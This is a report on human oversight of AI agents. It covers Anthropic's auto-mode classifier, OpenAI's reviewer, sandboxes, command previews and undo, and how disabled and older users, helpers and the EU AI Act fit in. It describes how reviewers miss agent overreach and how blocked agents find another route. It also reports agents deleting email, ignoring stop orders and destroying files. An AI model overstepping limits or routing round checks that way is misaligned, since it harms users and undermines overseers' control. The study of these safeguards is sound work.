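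The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic left these out so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and so that instructions planted in a file or web page can't reach it directly. The drawback is that the classifier may lack the information to judge what a script already in the project will do.

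In the invoice example, the classifier's input would include the user's instruction to send only the totals, which a busy overseer might have forgotten. But it could catch the mistake only if the agent's earlier commands showed that raw invoice rows had gone into report.csv.

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, the classifier worked in two stages. A fast filter flagged anything doubtful, and the model then reasoned about the flagged actions. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real overreach. Adding the second stage reduced the ordinary actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the overreach missed to 17%, the rates given earlier. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed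 code change without meaning to let it overwrite the change's recorded history.

Anthropic lets edits in the project folder skip review because programmers can inspect and reverse them with version control, which keeps earlier copies of each file. The shop owner from the earlier example may not use version control, or may not know how to restore yesterday's website. Unreviewed edits are therefore riskier for lay users than for the programmers Anthropic had in mind.

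### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code shows a notification and lists the action under a "Recently blocked" tab, where the user can approve another attempt. The agent often finds a different route. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to its ordinary prompts. Approving the prompted action switches auto mode back on. Users can't change either threshold. When an agent runs from a script with nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with the rest.

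The prompts come back after the classifier has refused several actions in a row. The user may not have answered a prompt for hours and now has to decide on another action. Someone using a screen reader first has to find out that the agent is waiting.

Users can also lift some blocks by writing to the agent, but they have to be specific. Writing "You can force-push" isn't enough, because the user must also name the branch (the line of work in the project) whose history the agent may overwrite. This stops the classifier from treating vague encouragement as consent. However, a lay user who doesn't know what a force-push is may copy the agent's description of it, and so meet the requirement without understanding what they have approved. Other blocks stay in place whatever the user writes, so the user has to leave auto mode to run those actions or carry them out personally.

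The classifier also applies limits that a user states in conversation, such as "don't push". It rereads the conversation at each check, so a limit is lost if compaction removes the message that stated it. Yue suspected the same kind of loss when an agent deleted her email. A "deny" rule in the settings doesn't depend on the conversation, but the user has to know that such rules exist.

### What the usage figures can show

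Anthropic's figures from real use seem to favour auto mode strongly. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a live company database.

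Users chose their own mode, and they had good reason to choose manual mode for risky work because Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If users followed that advice, they did the work most likely to damage a live database in manual mode, and the 6.3% would partly reflect how dangerous that work was.

Counting only flagged sessions causes another problem. Suppose the two modes were equally safe, each with serious harm in 63 of 100,000 sessions. If the safety system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. These numbers are invented, but longer auto mode sessions could plausibly trigger more flags. The bias could also make auto mode look worse than it is. Anthropic found a difference in the same direction at every severity level it tested, but that consistency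 doesn't rule out either problem.

"Manual approval" also doesn't mean that someone read every command. Anthropic counted 62% of users as having at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. The comparison is useful for deciding what most people should use by default, but less useful for someone who reads every request.

Anthropic could run a straightforward randomized trial by starting some new users in each mode and comparing serious harm across all their sessions, flagged or not. The trial would need a very large number of sessions because serious harm is rare.

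### Vague requests are harder to review

A reviewer that relies on the user's words works less well when those words are vague. *Overeager Coding Agents (2026)* notes that users rarely list what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer it. In one example, three of four coding agents destroyed an old settings file during an ordinary task.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. The user's goal was clear, but the exact target, the reach of the action or its risk was not. For example, a user might ask an agent to cancel a job when several jobs have similar names. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

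Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, gives the counts behind that figure. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions. The published rates imply that 51 of these were file edits that skipped review and that the classifier checked the other 64 and allowed them. Even a perfect check on file edits would therefore still have let through 45% of the unauthorised actions. The classifier also blocked 32% of the acceptable actions it reviewed, so it wasn't simply too lenient.

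The classifier missed actions with a single target more often than actions that affected many things. Its decisions seem to have depended on how dramatic an action looked, and cancelling one job doesn't look dramatic, even if it's the wrong job.

The 81% miss rate comes from difficult cases that Ji and colleagues deliberately chose, all from the work of running software systems, so it doesn't measure how often auto mode misses in everyday use. The test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the project. Outside specialists have also attacked automated reviewers, and developers have used the results to strengthen them, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI treats its reviewer as a guarantee. The ambiguity test still matters for lay users, who are more likely than programmers to write "get rid of the old ones" and leave the agent to decide which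 ones.

### Limits that don't need an answer

A sandbox is a closed environment that restricts which files and network connections an agent can reach. The overseer doesn't have to do anything to enforce these restrictions while the agent works. For example, an agent that can't reach the customer list can't send it to anyone, even if the overseer is too tired to pay attention.

OpenAI's Codex combines a sandbox with an automated reviewer. By default, the agent can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, all without network access. When it needs to do more, it makes a request, which a separate agent assesses in place of the user. The reviewer doesn't change the sandbox's file and network limits, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

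Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, the user would have received 720 prompts.

The automated reviewer greatly reduces the attention users need to give, but the tests of its judgment are more limited. Trębacz and colleagues found that it approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, which doesn't show that the users were right. It also refused 90.3% of synthetic examples of overreach. The reviewer checks only actions that cross the sandbox's boundary, so an agent could still ruin the files inside the permitted folder without a review.

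Someone also has to decide where the boundary goes. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because each new capability needs its own configuration. A lay user may need an expert to do this once, but not for every command after that.

A sandbox can't check whether a permitted action is what the user wanted. The invoice agent needs the invoices and a way to email the auditor, so any sandbox that lets it do its job also lets it send the wrong file.

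### Running a command before deciding

A sandbox also makes it possible to try a command and see what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which usually removes old build files and compiles a program again. What it removes depends on a file called a Makefile. The command deletes only the old build files in one project but deletes the program's source code and history in another, and someone who sees only the command can't tell which it will do.

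Caper saves a copy of the project, runs the agent's command in a sandbox with no network access and records the effects. It reduces the record to a short report of events such as file changes, attempted connections and access to passwords. A model then compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason for the rejection.

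In one test, a user asked an agent to update a database with `make migrate`, a command that also deleted three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update. Auto mode had allowed the original command, which was exactly what the user had asked for.

The researchers compared the approaches on 102 tasks with hidden harm, each paired with a harmless version that looked identical to anyone reading the command.

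| Who approved the commands | Harmful tasks that ended in harm | Harmless versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 71.6% | not applicable |
| Auto mode's rules, with a different model as classifier | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper, in place of that classifier in Claude Code | 6.9% | 2.0% |

This later, independent test covered auto mode's design but not the full product. Wu, Chen and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and a Chinese model as the agent, so Anthropic's own classifier might do better. They also built these tasks to hide harm from anyone who reads only the text. The gap was much smaller on 682 tasks from an existing benchmark, where harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks under auto mode's rules and 10.0% with Caper.

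The most useful result for human overseers may be that, without the report, the same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions, compared with 1.0% when it had the report. Asking it to predict a command's effects reduced harm but did not reduce the needless blocks. A stricter reviewer without evidence blocks most things, harmless or not, and a nervous lay user might do the same.

Nobody has yet tested whether people judge better with these reports. The typical report on the existing benchmark was about 900 characters long, so a screen reader speaking 150 words per minute could read it aloud in about a minute. But the report contains file paths and technical terms, so a lay user would need a plainer version.

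A preview can miss problems because a command may behave differently the second time it runs, or cause damage only later. With the network off, a preview can show that a program tried to send data, but not how a real website would have responded.

### What undo can't reach

Undo lets the user reverse an agent's action afterwards instead of checking a preview first. It works well for changes that stay inside software the user controls, but much less well once another person or company is involved.

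| Action | What the user can get back | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a project file | The earlier version, from a saved copy | Problems for anyone who used the new version |
| Moving an email to the trash | The email, until the service empties the trash | A late reply |
| Booking a ride | Often a cancellation | A fee |
| Sending an email | Nothing after any recall period ends | The recipient's copy |
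| Posting in public | Removal of the post | Copies, and people who have read it |
| Revealing a password | A new password | Whatever someone did with the old one |

Cancelling a booking is a second action that compensates for the first, and it may depend on someone else's agreement. Shi and DiFranzo searched 63 public papers and documents about agents for evidence of recovery, defined broadly to include stopping, reversing or compensating for an action. They found it clearly described in only two. Developers may offer more than they publish, but a user choosing an agent can't easily find out what it could put right.

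Even a perfect undo system helps only if someone notices the mistake and decides to reverse it. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues' system that holds back file changes for review. In this test, the agent received a summary of its own changes and had to decide whether to reverse them. It reversed something in 66 of the 102 harmful tasks, and the published figures imply that only three of those ended in harm. It reversed nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm.

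A simple comparison shows when undo protects people better than a prompt. Let *p* be the share of harmful actions that a person would refuse at a prompt, *n* the share they would notice afterwards while they could still act, and *r* the share of the damage that undo reverses. If prompts and undo are equally available, undo prevents more harm when:

*n* × *r* > *p*

The 1,053 paid testers refused 13.6% of planted commands. For people like them, undo would work better than approving commands in advance even if they noticed only one mistake in five and could reverse 80% of the damage, since that would reverse 16% of the total (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16). Undo is nearly useless for a leaked password, because almost none of the damage can be reversed. For a blind user whose agent reports that all went well, the chance of noticing a mistake may be smaller than the share of the damage that can be reversed.

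Yan suggests that reversible actions could go ahead after a short countdown, during which the user could cancel. This would help a quick reader who is watching, but it would bring back the deadline that shuts out slower overseers. For them, being able to undo the action afterwards matters more than the countdown. An undo button that stays in a predictable place for a week gives a switch user the same chance to reverse the action as everyone else.

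### Permission and preference

Developers and their critics disagree about whether fewer pauses leave users better protected. According to Willison, Anthropic's Cat Wu said that auto mode's risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer" for its main categories of risk. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent prompts push people towards broad rules or no safeguards at all, and that people approve some commands without understanding them.

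Critics worry that users lose track of what an agent does for them. Shi and DiFranzo argue that when people stop watching each step, they depend on the software around the agent to limit, record and check its actions and to repair mistakes. They warn that a request for confirmation comes too late if it appears after the agent has made a payment or sent a message. Michael and Roesner object to automatic approval that users don't know about. When the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking despite its "Needs approval" setting, the only way they found to stop this was to remove the agent's access to the tool. They accept that constant prompts wear people down, but want products to show when a model is deciding.

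Much of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of pause as one. An agent may pause to get permission for an action, or to find out which of several acceptable options the user wants. When the shopping agent in the earlier field study found several bottles of sparkling water at the same low price, it had permission to add any of them to the cart. An automated reviewer would have had no reason to block a lemon-flavored one, even if the user hated lemon.

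*Hedwig (2026)*, which proposes a coding agent that adjusts how often it checks in, distinguishes routine permission prompts from questions about choices the user would care about. The researchers simulated a cautious developer and a permissive one. A judge decided that the cautious developer would want to be consulted about four operations, such as adding a new function, and the permissive one about none. The researchers excluded Claude Code's permission prompts from the count because these appeared for both developers. A prompt that appears for every edit doesn't show that the agent has identified a choice that matters to the user.

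According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode replaces permission prompts and encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although Claude still asks when the user's instructions clearly depend on it. The "don't ask" setting, meant for automated runs, blocks every action that would need a permission prompt and disables the tool Claude uses to ask the user questions.

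The developers' tests provide fairly good evidence for using automated reviewers to decide whether an action should be permitted. When a command is clearly dangerous, an automated reviewer is likely to protect an inattentive user better than an approval prompt does. The tests provide little evidence about whether a reviewer can identify what a user would prefer, because nobody in them had to choose between equally safe options.

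The critics' evidence is less direct. Shi and DiFranzo studied documents, not users. In the Morae field study, blind and low-vision people were nearly always unaware that other options existed, but their agent had no automated reviewer, so a reviewer can't have caused the problem, though the study does show that one wouldn't have solved it. Removing permission prompts could also make things slightly worse, because a listener who hears a request to add a lemon-flavoured bottle to the cart at least learns which flavour the agent picked.

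Separate controls for dangerous actions and for choices between options would let people keep the pauses they value. A blind shopper could leave dangerous commands to a sandbox and an automated reviewer, and still have the agent stop when several products fit the request. Users can already do some of this by adding "ask me before you choose between products" to the instruction. That works only for choices they can foresee, and the people in the field study mostly didn't know there was anything to choose.

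## Help from other people

When a prompt is hard to answer, many people would ask someone. The shop owner with the photo gallery could ring a friend who programs, and a blind shopper could ask her sister which flavours of sparkling water cost the same. Unlike an automated reviewer, the sister may already know that the shopper hates lemon. But people who ask for help can easily end up letting the helper decide.

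Disability law distinguishes supported decision-making, in which a disabled person keeps the decision and chooses others to help with it, from substituted decision-making, in which someone else decides for them. A son who helps his disabled mother check an AI agent's payments can do either. He supports her decision if he says "you haven't used this company before", but makes it for her if he says "don't pay that".

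### Article 12 and the dispute over it

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and to exercise them, for instance by signing a contract. Mental capacity is a person's decision-making skills, which vary from person to person and with circumstances. Many legal systems take away someone's legal capacity if they judge the person's mental capacity too low.

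The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1 (2014)* rejects taking away people's legal right to make a decision because their decision-making is considered impaired. A state may do this because of a diagnosis, as an app would if it required family approval for everyone with dementia. It may also do it because a decision turned out badly, as an agent would if it locked payments after one bad purchase. Or it may test whether the person can understand and weigh the relevant information. The committee objects that states apply this test in a discriminatory way and that it relies on the presumption that the inner workings of the mind can be measured, even though it looks like the most reasonable of the three approaches.

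The committee wants states to provide support instead, such as a trusted person, help with communication, understandable information or a plan made in advance. People can refuse or end this support. If nobody can work out what someone wants, even after significant efforts, others should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, not what they think is best for the person. Suppose a woman who can no longer communicate has given $50 a month to a donkey sanctuary for 20 years. A relative acting in her "best interests" might cancel the payment to save money for her care, while someone interpreting her preferences would probably let it continue.

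The general comment originally defined substituted decision-making by three features: the person loses legal capacity, even for a single decision; someone else can appoint the decision-maker against the person's will; and decisions follow the person's supposed best interests. In the *General comment No. 1 (2014) Corrigendum* (2018), the committee changed the "and" before the last feature to "or". As a result, a court-imposed guardian who faithfully follows the person's wishes meets the corrected definition but not the original one.

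States have been slow to go this far. In 2023 the committee criticised Austria for the substituted decision-making that remained after a 2018 reform, according to excerpts collected by the International Disability Alliance. In 2025 it was still telling governments to abolish guardianship (International Disability Alliance, 2025). Legal scholars also disagree about cases in which the risk is serious, someone may be manipulating the person, or the person's wishes are unclear, and an agent that can spend money will create many such cases.

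### A helper who reads the screen

Sighted assistance for blind people should be an easier case, because the user often needs help only to access the prompt. Blind people ask relatives to read things out, or use video services such as Be My Eyes and Aira to reach sighted volunteers or trained staff. In the Copilot study described earlier, the interviewer ended up giving this help when participants asked what was happening on the screen.

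The helper can still take over part of the decision by accident. A helper who says "It wants to pay the roofer, looks fine" leaves out the amount and the account, and adds an opinion that nobody requested. Reading out the payee, the amount and the available answers leaves the judgement to the user. Users can ask helpers to do this, but they can't easily tell what a helper has skipped.

A helper looking through a phone camera or at a shared screen may also see a bank balance or private messages. A relative is more likely to recognise a suspicious bill, but the user may prefer to show it to a stranger. Calling someone for every approval would be tiresome, so sighted help suits occasional important decisions better than routine approvals. The Copilot study wasn't designed to test how much such help improves approvals, and its interviewer was easier to consult than most helpers would be because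 they were already in the session and knew the tool.

### When the system brings in the family

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied how AI systems involve other people in the decisions of older adults with cognitive impairment. The 45 participants were aged 60 or over, and doctors had assessed 22 as mildly impaired, 12 as moderately impaired and 11 as severely impaired. The researchers interviewed 31 of them. For the other 14, including everyone with a severe impairment, they interviewed a relative or a doctor instead.

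Participants used medical question-answering assistants, memory-training tools, health apps and chat companions. These mostly gave advice and didn't act on the user's behalf, so the study says little about agents' mistakes. It says more about how people feel when software sends them to somebody else. From the interviews, Meng and colleagues identified five kinds of intervention:

| Intervention | What participants encountered | What some disliked |
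|---|---|---|
| AI capability constraint | An assistant that listed possible causes of dizziness and suggested a doctor | Being sent to a doctor when they wanted a general idea |
| Human oversight embedding | A change to a reminder that needed a relative's face recognition | Needing approval for decisions they could make |
| Cognitive engagement maintenance | Questions that helped a man remember where he had left his medicine | Repeated questions when they were tired |
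| Human–AI relationship regulation | A chatbot that stopped and suggested doing something else | Limits on chatting time |
| Risk transparency and control | Notices that the system was recording | Warnings they didn't understand |

Meng and colleagues see cognitive engagement maintenance as a way to keep people thinking for themselves. They classify the other four as protection, which limits what the system does or who can authorise it.

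Human oversight embedding comes closest to an approval prompt. One system told a 70-year-old man with a mild impairment not to decide by himself and to show its advice to his daughter. She read it and, he said, "told me what to do", so a decision that was at first shared ended up being hers. Another system required a second person's face before a 60-year-old man could change the time of a reminder. That check might be worthwhile before a large payment, but it seems excessive for a reminder.

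Doctors and relatives valued these checks because they made an identifiable person responsible and kept people from acting directly on bad advice. But the study relied on interviews and didn't measure whether the checks prevented any harm. The evidence that the checks restricted people is more direct, since it came from those people themselves. Almost everyone with a mild impairment, and many with a moderate one, described such tensions.

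Such tensions were largely absent from the accounts of people with severe impairments, but this is weak evidence that those people were content. Meng and colleagues sensibly drew conclusions about feelings only from direct interviews, and removed or reworded carers' guesses about what patients felt. As a result, the study could hardly have detected resentment among people with severe impairments even if all 11 felt it. A carer said of one woman, "She just does whatever she's told." She might have been content, resigned or unable to object.

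Some people come to prefer more limits. A 69-year-old man with a moderate impairment said he would once have been angry about receiving so little information, but it now suited him. The researchers knew this because they asked him. For people who can't take part in an interview, Meng and colleagues suggest combining carers' accounts with observation or records of use. Records could show, for example, how often the person starts an interaction or tries to change the system's suggestion, and how often a relative presses the button for them.

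### When people want an agent to step in

Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025), in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, asked people to react to short illustrated stories about imagined agents. The participants were 16 older adults who considered themselves healthy and nine pairs, each made up of an older adult with memory problems and a family carer. In one story, an agent tells a woman that she has been giving her niece an unusually large amount of money. In another, an agent reports someone's overspending to their spouse.

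The healthy group mostly wanted an agent that stayed in the background and followed instructions. People with memory problems were more willing to let an agent take the initiative. One man said that if he often made such mistakes, "my children need to know". A 70-year-old woman wanted her legal documents to give the agent a role in carrying out her wishes once she could no longer speak for herself. Carers, who felt responsible for what happened, tended to want the final say.

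Several participants expected an agent to be more neutral than a relative. One described a friend whose son and lawyer had changed her will without consulting her. The friend was afraid that she would lose her son's love if she objected. An agent could raise the matter without risking a family relationship of its own. However, an agent that the son had set up and that reported to him would only appear neutral.

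The two groups overlapped. Seven of the 16 "healthy" people also reported memory problems, and only one of the nine in the other group had a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment. People in that group attended with their carers, so anyone who resented a carer's control would have had to say so in front of the carer. Participants also judged stories about agents they had never used. The study is still useful evidence that people with memory problems don't all want the same protection, and that some want to arrange it early.

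### What parents do for their adult children

Tyshka, Macklem-Zabel and colleagues (2026), in *What's going to happen after I'm gone?*, interviewed 16 parents from 13 families about their adult children with intellectual and developmental disabilities, who were aged 20 to 46 and preparing to live more independently. The interviews covered support in daily life and included questions about technology, but the study did not test an AI agent.

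Parents generally tried to do things with their children rather than for them. They would prompt a task, help with it and check the result, then gradually do less as their child learned. A helper might at first sit beside the user when an agent asked for approval, later only remind them to respond, and eventually look only at the list of completed payments. Software that permanently assigned approval to the helper would prevent this gradual change.

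Parents took over when they thought the person lacked the skill, when safety was at stake or when time was short. They usually handled all financial matters themselves. Some admitted that doing a task themselves was quicker than waiting. A deadline on an approval prompt would add to the time pressure, and a parent who meant to explain the prompt could end up answering it instead.

Even parents with decades of experience could misjudge their children. One was surprised to learn that their son could cook a pizza in the oven. Another was happy to let their son learn from his mistakes with household tasks, but mistakes with medicine were too dangerous. After he stopped taking it and a blood test showed dangerous results, the parent began checking his medicine every day.

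Tyshka and colleagues acknowledge that parents' accounts are incomplete, and plan to work with the adult children themselves. Until then, the study can show when parents think they should take over, but not how often their children agree.

### One unusual bill, four arrangements

Suppose a widow with mild memory problems has an agent that pays her household bills, which are usually under $200. One morning the agent finds an emailed invoice for $1,840 from a roofing company it has never paid. A roofer did come in the spring, but she can't remember whether she paid him. Her son takes about two hours to answer a message.

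If she decides alone, she can answer in a few minutes and nobody else learns about the bill. The agent could help by searching her bank records for an earlier payment to a roofer. But if the invoice is a convincing fake, she may have nobody to point it out.

A helper can explain a decision and leave it to the overseer. For example, an overseer might send an invoice to her son, who tells her that the company's name differs by one letter from the name on the estimate she got in spring. She still decides whether to pay. Ireland has a formal role for such helpers, called a decision-making assistant. According to Ireland's health service (HSE, 2024), the assistant obtains and explains information, but the person still makes the decision and doesn't have to pass a capacity assessment first. Few people seem to have used the role so far. A presentation from December 2024 counted 50 notified agreements.

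Under joint approval, the agent pays only if the overseer and the helper both say yes. Irish law has a similar role, the co-decision-maker. According to Trinity College Dublin, the person chooses someone they trust, the two make certain decisions together, and a state service checks that the arrangement is working.

A helper can also decide on the user's behalf. For example, an agent working for a woman might send its prompts to her son, whose answer is final. Post's *Assisted Decision Making* describes how a court in Ireland can appoint a decision-making representative for a person who is unable to make certain decisions, and the court lists the decisions covered. A son who knows his mother's password has the same power in practice, but no court has appointed him or limited which decisions he can make.

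| Arrangement | Delay | What the son sees | Opportunity for financial abuse | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She decides alone | Minutes | Nothing | Outsiders can deceive her | She is |
| He explains | About two hours if she waits for him | The bill she sends | He can mislead her | She is |
| Both approve | At least about two hours | Every bill that needs approval | He can pressure her or block payments | They share it |
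| He decides | About two hours | Potentially all her finances | He can pay himself | He is, within his authority |

(The responsibility column follows the Irish roles, and informal arrangements may work differently. It leaves aside any duties of the company that provides the agent.)

A two-hour delay hardly matters for a bill due in a month, but would be too long for a fare held for ten minutes. The agent could cause fewer delays by involving the son only in payments above an amount his mother has chosen.

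Joint approval protects her best when the two judge separately. Suppose, using invented figures, that she would approve half of all fake invoices and he would approve 30%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both would approve only 15% (0.5 × 0.3). If each also wrongly refuses one genuine bill in ten, joint approval delays 19% of genuine bills (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). But if he approves whatever she has already approved, half of the fakes still go through, and she has waited two hours without any added protection. The agent therefore probably shouldn't show either person the other's answer first. This conflicts with the idea of deciding together, which depends on talking, but the two could each give a first answer and discuss the bill only if they disagree.

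A helper isn't always more reliable than the person they help. Five of the nine carers in the study by Chang and colleagues reported memory problems of their own.

The son may also be the person his mother needs protection from. Joint approval stops him from paying himself secretly, but it protects her only if she feels able to refuse him. The woman with the altered will apparently didn't feel able to confront her son. The UN Committee lists fear, aggression, threats, deception and manipulation as signs of undue influence by a supporter. It also wants other people to be able to challenge a supporter who ignores the person's wishes. An agent could help by showing the mother everything her son has approved, letting her end the arrangement herself, and requiring someone else's approval for any payment to him. None of the three studies measured financial abuse, so the table compares opportunities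 for it, not how often it happens.

Privacy depends on how much information the helper receives as well as on who makes the decisions. In Ireland, a decision-making assistant can access a person's records only if their agreement includes that task, according to The Echo's *What is assisted decision-making?*. An agent could follow the same principle by sending a son who helps his parent a single invoice rather than giving him access to the whole mailbox.

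### Trusted contacts in current products

Makers of AI products have begun to let users name another person, though for a purpose other than overseeing agents. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that can alert one chosen adult if a user may be at serious risk of self-harm. The contact must accept an invitation within a week. If the automated system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and trained staff review the case before any alert is sent. OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour. The alert gives the general reason but no chat details. The user can remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

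Trusted Contact gives the other person no power to approve or stop an agent's actions. Family approval does not yet seem to be a standard feature of general-purpose agents, although some of the health systems that Meng and colleagues studied had it. A user who wants a second opinion on a payment therefore has to arrange it outside the agent, by forwarding the bill or, less safely, sharing a password.

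Parts of OpenAI's design would suit payments well. The user chooses the contact, both agree, either can leave, and the contact learns very little. The son in the example could get a message that his mother's agent had a large payment to a new company waiting. The message wouldn't name the company and he couldn't block the payment, but he could ring her. Some people would dislike even that. In the study by Chang and colleagues, a woman with memory problems worried that an agent might "rat you out" to the children about bad driving.

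### Protection and the right to take risks

People who favour protection talk about harm they have seen or fear, and about who will be held responsible for it. A doctor interviewed by Meng and colleagues said that users with cognitive impairment were "more vulnerable than others" and that people felt more secure because doctors were accountable. Another doctor wanted to stop bad information "at the source", before it entered patients' minds. For the parent whose son had stopped taking his medicine, daily checks were a response to that.

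People who object to protection say they want to be treated as adults. A 67-year-old man whose system kept telling him to consult his family said, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity". The man who couldn't change his own reminder said this kind of care made him "suffocate". The UN Committee holds that protection must respect "the right to take risks and make mistakes". Some disability researchers call this the dignity of risk, meaning that people with cognitive disabilities should be able to make choices and accept reasonable risks as others do.

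The two sides disagree least about small losses. Few carers would demand a second signature for a $15 purchase, and the parents in the study by Tyshka and colleagues let many minor mistakes pass. They disagree most when someone understands the warning and still wants to go ahead. If the widow believes that she owes the roofer money, showing her proof of an earlier payment helps her do what she wants, which is to pay her debts. If she accepts that the invoice is probably fake but insists on paying because the man on the phone was kind, her son has nothing left to explain. A protective relative would block the payment. On the committee's view, overruling her for her own good seems hard to justify unless the same rule would also stop a customer without a disability.

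That comparison suggests a way to avoid some of the conflict. Delaying every large first payment to a new company treats all customers alike, unlike a delay that starts with a dementia diagnosis. Family approval could likewise be an option for anyone, with the user choosing the person, the amount and the circumstances in which it begins.

It is hard to get people to choose such help in time. Most of the healthy older adults in Chang and colleagues' study expected to recognise their own decline. Seven of the healthy group had reported memory problems. One of them, a man who was shown a story about unpaid bills, replied that other people might forget but "I don't forget".

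## What law and standards require

Companies that make or use AI agents have legal duties. In the European Union, the AI Act will regulate human oversight of some AI systems, and separate laws require many digital services to be accessible. The United States has no general federal law on overseeing AI, so disabled overseers there rely mainly on disability law. Legislators wrote most of these rules without considering prompts that ask a person to approve an agent's action, and it's often unclear whether the rules cover the person answering the prompt.

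### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. An agent that buys groceries usually isn't high-risk. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. Someone who uses an agent only in private life doesn't count as a deployer, so the deployer's duties would help a bank's loan officer but not the widow with the roofing bill.

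Providers have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much
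- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The stop requirement is the most concrete item on the list. A high-risk system that kept going after an order to stop, as Yue's email agent did, would be hard to defend under Article 14. The list is much vaguer about the earlier steps and doesn't mention noticing a request, reading it with assistive technology or having enough time to answer.

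The duty on automation bias is also weak because it concerns awareness, not behaviour. The developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues didn't review actions more closely when they knew about the dangers. A provider could arguably satisfy the wording by putting a warning about automation bias in the training slides, even if no one caught more mistakes as a result.

*Article 26*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires deployers to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority matters because a reviewer who spots a bad decision can't do much if only a manager may stop it. The article doesn't define competence or explain how to prove it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

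For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. There are exceptions for police, border and asylum work.

### Rules that don't apply yet

The EU has postponed all these duties. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market when the rules start will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly.

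The amendments also softened a broader AI literacy duty that already applies. Companies now have to support the development of sufficient AI literacy among their staff, rather than ensure it.

Guidance on oversight itself is still missing. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk and leave the requirements to later guidelines. They aren't binding, but they could matter to makers of general-purpose agents. If a company presents its agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the agent as high-risk. A ban in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the company's advertising promoted those uses. Adding an approval prompt wouldn't help either because, as the law firm Arthur Cox points out, human involvement doesn't affect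 the classification.

In November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for organisations that must assess how a high-risk system affects people's rights. It is open for comment until 15 January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The assessment must describe how the organisation will carry out human oversight, but an accurate description does not guarantee that the oversight will be effective.

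### Does the accessibility duty reach the overseer's screen?

The original proposal for the AI Act left accessibility to voluntary codes of conduct for systems that weren't high-risk, and the European Disability Forum (2022) campaigned for a mandatory duty. Article 16(l) of the final Act requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that those systems meet accessibility requirements in accordance with two earlier EU laws: the Web Accessibility Directive, which covers public bodies, and the European Accessibility Act, which covers certain products and consumer services (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 16*).

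Suppose a bank uses a high-risk system to assess loan applications. Customers apply through a web page, and a loan officer reviews the system's decisions on an internal dashboard. Article 16(l) clearly covers the customers' page, but its wording does not settle whether it also covers the officer's dashboard.

Article 16(l) arguably covers the dashboard, because it refers to the whole system and makes no exception for the parts that staff use. *Recital 80* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the Act's introduction, calls for equal access for everyone "potentially affected by or using AI technologies", which includes a loan officer using the system.

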